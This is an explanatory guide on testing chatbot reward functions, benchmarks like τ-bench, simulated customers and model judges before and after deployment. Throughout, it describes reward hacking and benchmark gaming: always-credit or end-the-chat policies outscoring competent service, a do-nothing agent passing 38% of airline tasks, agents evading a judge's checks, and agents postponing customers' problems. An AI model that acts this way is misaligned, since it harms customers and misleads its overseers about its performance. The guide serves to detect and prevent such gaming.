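Suppose the phone company has a new draft reward for complaints about high bills. It gives 4 points if the customer doesn't come back about the same bill within seven days and 2 points for a rating of 4 or 5. It subtracts 1 point for a transfer to an employee. The company's numbers are again invented.

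### Rank a dozen conversations by hand

Employees first write roughly a dozen short conversations, including good ones and the failures that worry the company most. Two or three people rank the conversations from best to worst before anyone calculates the rewards. Twelve conversations make 66 pairs, and any pair that the reward ranks differently than the people did points to a possible fault.

Four conversations are enough to show that the company's original reward fails this test. It gave 6 points each to an honest sale and a false one, and 2 points each to an honest repair and a useless link. Suppose people rank the honest sale first, followed by the repair, the link and the false sale. The reward orders two of the six pairs correctly, reverses two and ties two.

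*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) used this comparison as one of eight sanity checks on published rewards for self-driving cars. The paper reviewed 19 papers and reconstructed the rewards of ten in detail. Nine of those could be used to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher.

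The most informative pairs differ in only one respect. Knox and colleagues suggest taking an example of unwanted behaviour, changing just enough to remove it, and scoring both versions. The phone company could delete the false explanation from a sales conversation and keep everything else, including the sale. If the score stays the same, the reward doesn't discourage the lie, and if the score falls, the reward encourages the lie.

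The sales manager and the service manager may also rank a pushy sale differently. No reward can match both rankings, so they have to settle the question before anyone adjusts a weight. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, but warns that the result may be unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

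### Check how much risk the reward accepts

A reward can put every conversation in the right order and still encourage reckless gambles. To test for this, Knox and colleagues compare a safe outcome $B$ with a gamble that ends in either a better outcome $C$ or a worse one $A$. If $G$ is the total reward, the agent is indifferent when the probability $p$ of success satisfies

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

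For the cars, the safe outcome is staying parked, and the gamble is a drive that may end in a crash. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, driving would have scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for such a driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

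Suppose the phone company's chatbot can either answer a customer's question about refunds from memory or transfer her to an employee who will settle it. Leaving ratings aside, the transfer earns 4 − 1 = 3 points. A correct answer earns 4, and a wrong one earns 0 because she comes back. The chatbot therefore scores better by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 75%, even if that leaves almost a one-in-four chance of a false answer. To lower the acceptable risk to one in a hundred, the company would have to score a false answer at −96 points. When the required penalty is this large, the restriction on answering probably belongs in the software as a fixed limit.

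### Score crude policies

The company next uses the reward to score some policies that are too simple for anyone to want. It can estimate their results from old records, a small simulation or, where this harms nobody, a brief trial. If any of them scores higher than a competent conversation, the reward is wrong, and a better training method will only teach the chatbot the wrong behaviour faster.

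| Policy for bill complaints | Doesn't return in 7 days | Good rating | Transferred | Draft reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent conversation | 85% | 60% | 20% | 4.4 |
| Transfer everyone | 90% | 55% | 100% | 3.7 |
| Transfer no one | 70% | 40% | 0% | 3.6 |
| End the chat at once | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Always credit 25 euros | 90% | 90% | 0% | 5.4 |

The draft reward fails because it doesn't subtract points for credits. When an employee handles a conversation, the company spends 4 euros and the chatbot loses 1 point. At the same rate, the company can subtract 0.25 points for every euro the chatbot credits that the company didn't owe. If 80% of the automatic credits go to customers who were owed nothing, the policy's average reward falls by 5 points to 0.4. The competent chatbot credits only what customers are owed, so it still earns 4.4.

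An average over all complaints can hide another failure. Suppose some customers complain about a fee that the company is entitled to charge. If the chatbot explains the fee competently, 55% of them don't return, 10% give a good rating and half are transferred. The explanation therefore earns 2.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.9 points, less than the 2.0 for ending the chat at once. To catch such failures, the company has to run the test separately for each type of request. In this case, it could give the 4 points only if the customer received a correct answer and didn't return.

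### Vary the weights

The company then changes one weight at a time and records the value at which a different policy scores highest. The table uses the averages above, with the new deduction for credits.

| Term | Chosen weight | Range in which the competent conversation scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Customer doesn't return | 4 | 0 to 18 |
| Good rating | 2 | 0 to about 15 |
| Penalty for a transfer | 1 | 0.125 to 5 |
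| Penalty per euro not owed | 0.25 | Above 0.05 |

These ranges are reassuringly wide. In the earlier example of whether to push a plan or repair the bill first, the best policy changed when a sale's weight passed 2.5, so at a weight of 2.4 or 2.6, a small adjustment could have changed which policy was best.

Changing one weight at a time can miss bad combinations. For example, a weight of 8 for customers who don't return and a penalty of 0.3 for a transfer are both within their ranges, but together they give 8.00 points for transferring everyone and 7.94 for the competent conversation. The test also compares only the policies on the list, and training may find one that nobody thought of, so the company should do a few short training runs with different weights and read the conversations that score highest.

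### The problem with adjusting until it works

Most people design rewards by trial and error, changing the reward between training runs until the agent looks good. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done this, as had 92% of the 24 experts surveyed for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023).

Booth and colleagues tested the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward in the study consists of four numbers, one each for being only hungry, only thirsty, both, or neither.

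The researchers trained simulated agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. In comparisons between four algorithms on 107 rewards, the highest correlation was 0.25.

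The researchers also asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to design a reward for this task. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy differed from the intended one in at least some layouts of the grid. Among 22 fully or partly successful participants who had tried several rewards, 15 (68%) submitted one that did much worse than one of their earlier attempts under at least one standard algorithm.

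A common cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed and forgot that rewards add up over time. One participant gave the agent 0.3 points for every step at which it was hungry but not thirsty, since that seemed better than being both. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. A company makes the same mistake if it gives a chatbot points for every polite reply, because a long polite chat earns more points than a short one that solves the problem.

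A grid world is far simpler than customer service, and a language model can already hold a conversation before training starts. The problem may therefore be smaller for chatbots than the near-zero correlations suggest. Still, a company that changes its training method or discount factor shouldn't assume that its old reward will still work as well.

Knox and colleagues accept changes to a reward after training if the designer has learned something about what the task requires from the agent's behaviour. For example, a company whose chatbot gives credits to everyone learns that it left the cost of credits out of the reward. The company learns little about how the chatbot will treat later customers if it only adjusts the weights until one demonstration looks good.

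The reward also can't serve as the measure of success. In the bank-support experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, the average reward rose from 1.58 to 2.16, but a third of the 12 test conversations failed both before and after training. The agent had stopped choosing the wrong tool and now failed on procedure and conversation quality.

### Benchmarks need the same tests

Companies often test agents on public benchmarks, whose scoring rules can have the same faults as a reward. The best-known benchmark for customer service is τ-bench (Tau-Bench), which the company Sierra released in June 2024. In it, a language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent has to follow the business's rules and use its tools.

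*Counsel* (2026) describes software that compares the database at the end of a conversation with the correct version. It also checks whether the agent told the customer required facts, such as a price. This scoring is objective and takes few resources, and the agent can reach the right result through different steps.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent could pass 38% of the airline tasks by returning empty responses. In those tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. An agent based on GPT-4o that tried to help passed 35% of all the airline tasks. The same weakness affected 6% of the shop tasks.

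The researchers found a second shortcut in the check for required facts, which looks for certain text in the agent's messages. An agent that sent the customer the whole database would pass another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks.

The 38% is a useless agent's score, not the amount by which a real agent's score is too high. A real agent may earn its points on these tasks by looking up the ticket and explaining the refusal, but the score alone doesn't show whether it did that or never replied. Half of the 26 results on Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard are below 38%. The leaderboard dropped one type of agent in December 2025 because that agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

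The flaw matters more when a company uses the benchmark for training. Zhao and colleagues trained their agent on all 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, and removed the check for required facts. If they used the original tasks, an agent that did nothing would have earned the full point on about 26 of the 165 tasks (16%). The other tasks still required action, which may be why the agent didn't learn to stay silent.

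### What later versions corrected

Zhu's team has since released a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring 38%, according to UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. *SABER* (2025) describes other errors in airline tasks, which have contradictory booking rules, and in shop tasks, where the customer asks to pay "with the credit card" but has several. Its corrected version is called τ-Bench Verified. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26.

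Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* includes corrections from outside audits like these. Barres, one of its developers, says it was released on 18 March 2026, and EvalScope's *τ³-bench* reports more than 75 corrected tasks.

The corrections may not have removed the original weakness everywhere. In a sample task that EvalScope publishes for the new version, a customer wants to cancel a flight and the agent should refuse. The task includes this requirement, but its score depends only on the database and on required facts, and it has no required facts. Unless the software checks something else, an agent that does nothing would still pass.

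*ReIn* (2026) kept idle agents from passing any tasks by dropping those that leave the database unchanged, along with those that require a transfer to a human. This left 27 of 50 airline tasks and 71 of 115 shop tasks, which can't test whether an agent knows when to refuse or ask for help. For a company's own tests, it is better to keep the dropped tasks and require the agent, for example, to look up a ticket and tell the customer why it can't be changed. In its checklist, UIUC Kang Lab also asks benchmark designers to publish the score of an agent that does nothing.

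### Simulated customers as measuring instruments

A simulated customer's scores mean little until someone has compared them with something known, because two simulated customers can score the same agents very differently. Su and colleagues (2026) found this with SalesLLM, a sales benchmark with 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English. Tannenbaum reports their finding that, in the English scenarios, different models' scores under two simulated customers had a correlation of only 0.24.

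With a correlation of 0.24, one set of scores accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. A company that picked its sales agent with one simulator could easily have picked a different agent with the other. However, the benchmark compared only 15 models. If the correlation includes all of them, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the true agreement could be much stronger or absent. A low correlation is also more likely when the models are about equally good. The correlation also doesn't show which simulator, if either, behaves like real customers.

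To find that out, the phone company can give the simulated customer the opening messages of real conversations, then compare how often simulated and real customers buy, give up, ask for a human or dispute an answer, and how long they stay. Matching averages aren't enough, because the company wants to know which version of its chatbot is better. It should also take pairs of older versions that it has already tested against each other on real customers, and check whether the same version does better with simulated customers.

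If the simulator picks the right winner in nine of ten pairs of old versions, random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. With six right out of ten, the simulator could be no better than guessing. The old versions must also be similar in kind to the new one, because a simulator that can rank two sets of prompts may still fail with an agent that has spent thousands of training steps learning what works on that simulator.

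For this reason, the company should test the trained agent with a simulated customer not used in training. Tannenbaum planned to use both of SalesLLM's simulators for his sales agent, one a model trained to play customers and the other GPT-4o. A second simulator can reveal that an agent has learned the first one's quirks, but both may share a weakness, such as accepting whatever the seller claims.

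### Model judges as measuring instruments

A model judge needs similar checks. People should label a random sample of conversations without knowing which version produced them or what the judge decided. From these labels, the company can estimate the judge's sensitivity $u$, the share of real errors that it flags, and its false-alarm rate $f$, the share of correct conversations that it flags. If the judge flags a share $m$ of all conversations, the true error rate is about

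$$e = \frac{m - f}{u - f}$$

Suppose the judge catches 74% of errors, wrongly flags 3% of correct conversations, and flags 10% of all conversations. The true error rate is then (0.10 − 0.03)/(0.74 − 0.03), or 9.9%. After training, the judge flags only 6%. But if the chatbot has learned to make errors that the judge tends to miss, the judge may now catch only 30% of errors. The true error rate would then be (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.30 − 0.03), or 11.1%, so the chatbot would have become worse while its score improved. The company can detect this only if people also label conversations from the new version.

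When the same model supplies both the reward and the test score, its mistakes inflate both. The overlap was greater in InteractCS-RL, where the simulated customer rated its own satisfaction and that rating went into the reward. Scoring with a judge that wasn't used in training reduces this risk, but the judge must also be checked against the result the company wants. T-Tech's judge often agreed with human readers but still preferred the agent that did worst with customers.

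A model judge should also be compared with people, not only with another model. Narayanan and colleagues checked their judge against GPT-4o-mini on 38 conversations. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.78, and they agreed perfectly about invented facts, which could mean that both were right or that both missed the same inventions. Tannenbaum's plan is stronger here because it has three trained annotators rescore 500 sales dialogues without knowing who the seller is.

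The company can also test the judge with crude policies, such as submitting an empty reply, a confident reply with the wrong number, or only the sentence "Your problem is now solved." Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, accepted empty replies as correct when a task had no answer.

### Compare versions with real customers

A chatbot that passes all these tests is ready for a trial with real customers. The company randomly assigns each customer to the old or the new version and gives her the same version whenever she returns. If customers could switch, one version would have to handle problems caused by the other.

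Before the trial, the company can check its testing system with an A/A test, in which both groups get the old version. A difference beyond chance suggests a fault in how the company assigns customers or records results. Tannenbaum ran this test on 100 websites in the two months before his trial, and 98 passed. A few failures are expected by chance.

Next the company decides how many conversations it needs. Suppose 29% of customers contact it again within 30 days under the old version, and it wants to notice if the new version raises this to 31%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

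$$n \approx \frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.02^2} = 8{,}400$$

Here $p$ is the average of the two rates and $d$ is the difference between them. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 reflects the 5% risk and the 0.84 reflects the 80% chance. Without the rounding, the answer is about 8,240. The formula treats conversations as independent, so the company should count only each customer's first conversation in the trial. To detect a rise of one point instead of two, it would need about four times as many conversations.

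Even with 8,400 conversations in each group, the margin of error on the measured difference is about 1.4 points. If repeat contact rises by one point in the trial, the result isn't statistically significant, but the true rise could be as high as 2.4 points, so the trial doesn't prove that the new version is harmless. The company can require the whole 95% interval to stay below two points, which means a measured rise of at most about 0.6. A new version that is exactly as good as the old one would pass this test about four times in five.

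### Measures to watch after launch

The phone company's reward depends partly on whether customers return within seven days, so the chatbot may learn to delay their return instead of preventing it. The company can use repeat contact within 30 days as a check measure. It could also track cancellations, the amount credited, and how often customers ask for an employee more than once.

When an outcome is delayed, the company has to keep tracking customers after the last one enters the trial. If she enters on day 28, the company won't know until day 58 whether she came back within 30 days. Measuring everyone on day 28 would make both versions seem better than they are, because many customers would have had only a few days to return. Tannenbaum's plan allowed for such delays by subtracting from revenue any refunds and cancellations in the 30 days after the trial.

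Experts should also review a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which version they are reading. The sample has to include conversations that ended without a complaint, because a customer who believes a false answer doesn't complain. If experts review 400 conversations from one version and find errors in 3%, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large increase in errors but not a small one.

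Some errors need stricter limits than an average score provides. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that an agent should succeed in at least 90% of simulated cases of fraud, account compromise and identity verification before release. The advantage of this rule is that a high average can't make up for failures in these cases, but it would still allow the release of an agent that failed in one fraud case out of ten.

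The comparison should continue on a smaller scale after launch. Prices, products and customers change, and a reward that worked in spring may encourage the wrong behaviour after a price rise in autumn. If the phone company keeps 5% of customers on the old version, it can tell whether a later drop in ratings comes from the new chatbot or the new prices. It should end the comparison if the old version proves harmful.

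### Decide in advance when to stop

If a manager checks a trial's results every few days and stops as soon as they look good, the risk of a false alarm rises above the intended 5%. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the overall risk is about 14%. The company should fix the number of conversations, the main measure and the date of the analysis before the trial starts, or use a statistical method that allows for repeated checks.

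The trial also needs a rule for harm, so that the phone company can stop a dangerous chatbot without waiting 58 days. The company might switch off the new version at once if it pays money into the wrong account, and pause it if experts find critical errors in at least five of the first 100 conversations they review. If the true rate of such errors is 1%, the company would pause only about one trial in 300 by chance.

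The rule should also cover conflicting results, such as containment rising by ten points while repeat contact exceeds its limit. Otherwise, a manager who wants the savings can argue afterward that containment was the main measure.

### From warning sign to next test

| Warning sign | Likely fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises, but experts find as many errors as before | The reward leaves something out, or the agent exploits the judge | Have people label the highest-scoring conversations without seeing the scores |
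| Containment and repeat contact both rise | The chatbot blocks transfers or ends chats early | Score "transfer no one" and "end the chat at once" for each type of request |
| Transfers almost disappear during training | Problems that staff solve earn nothing, or the penalty is too high | Score a successful transfer against a failed attempt, then vary the penalty |
| Ratings rise along with credits | Credits cost the chatbot too little | Score "always credit 25 euros" |
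| Sales and cancellations both rise | The reward comes too early to reflect misleading claims | Remove the claim from a conversation, keep the sale and compare the scores |
| A small change in a weight reverses the chatbot's behaviour | Two very different policies earn almost the same reward | Vary weights in pairs, and consider a constraint |
| The agent improves with one simulated customer but not another | It has learned one simulator's quirks | Check which simulator picked the winners of past live trials |
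| The judge flags fewer errors, but complaints don't fall | The judge misses the new version's errors | Estimate its sensitivity again on new conversations |
| Returns fall within 7 days but not within 30 | The chatbot postpones problems | Lengthen the episode and review the customers who came back late |
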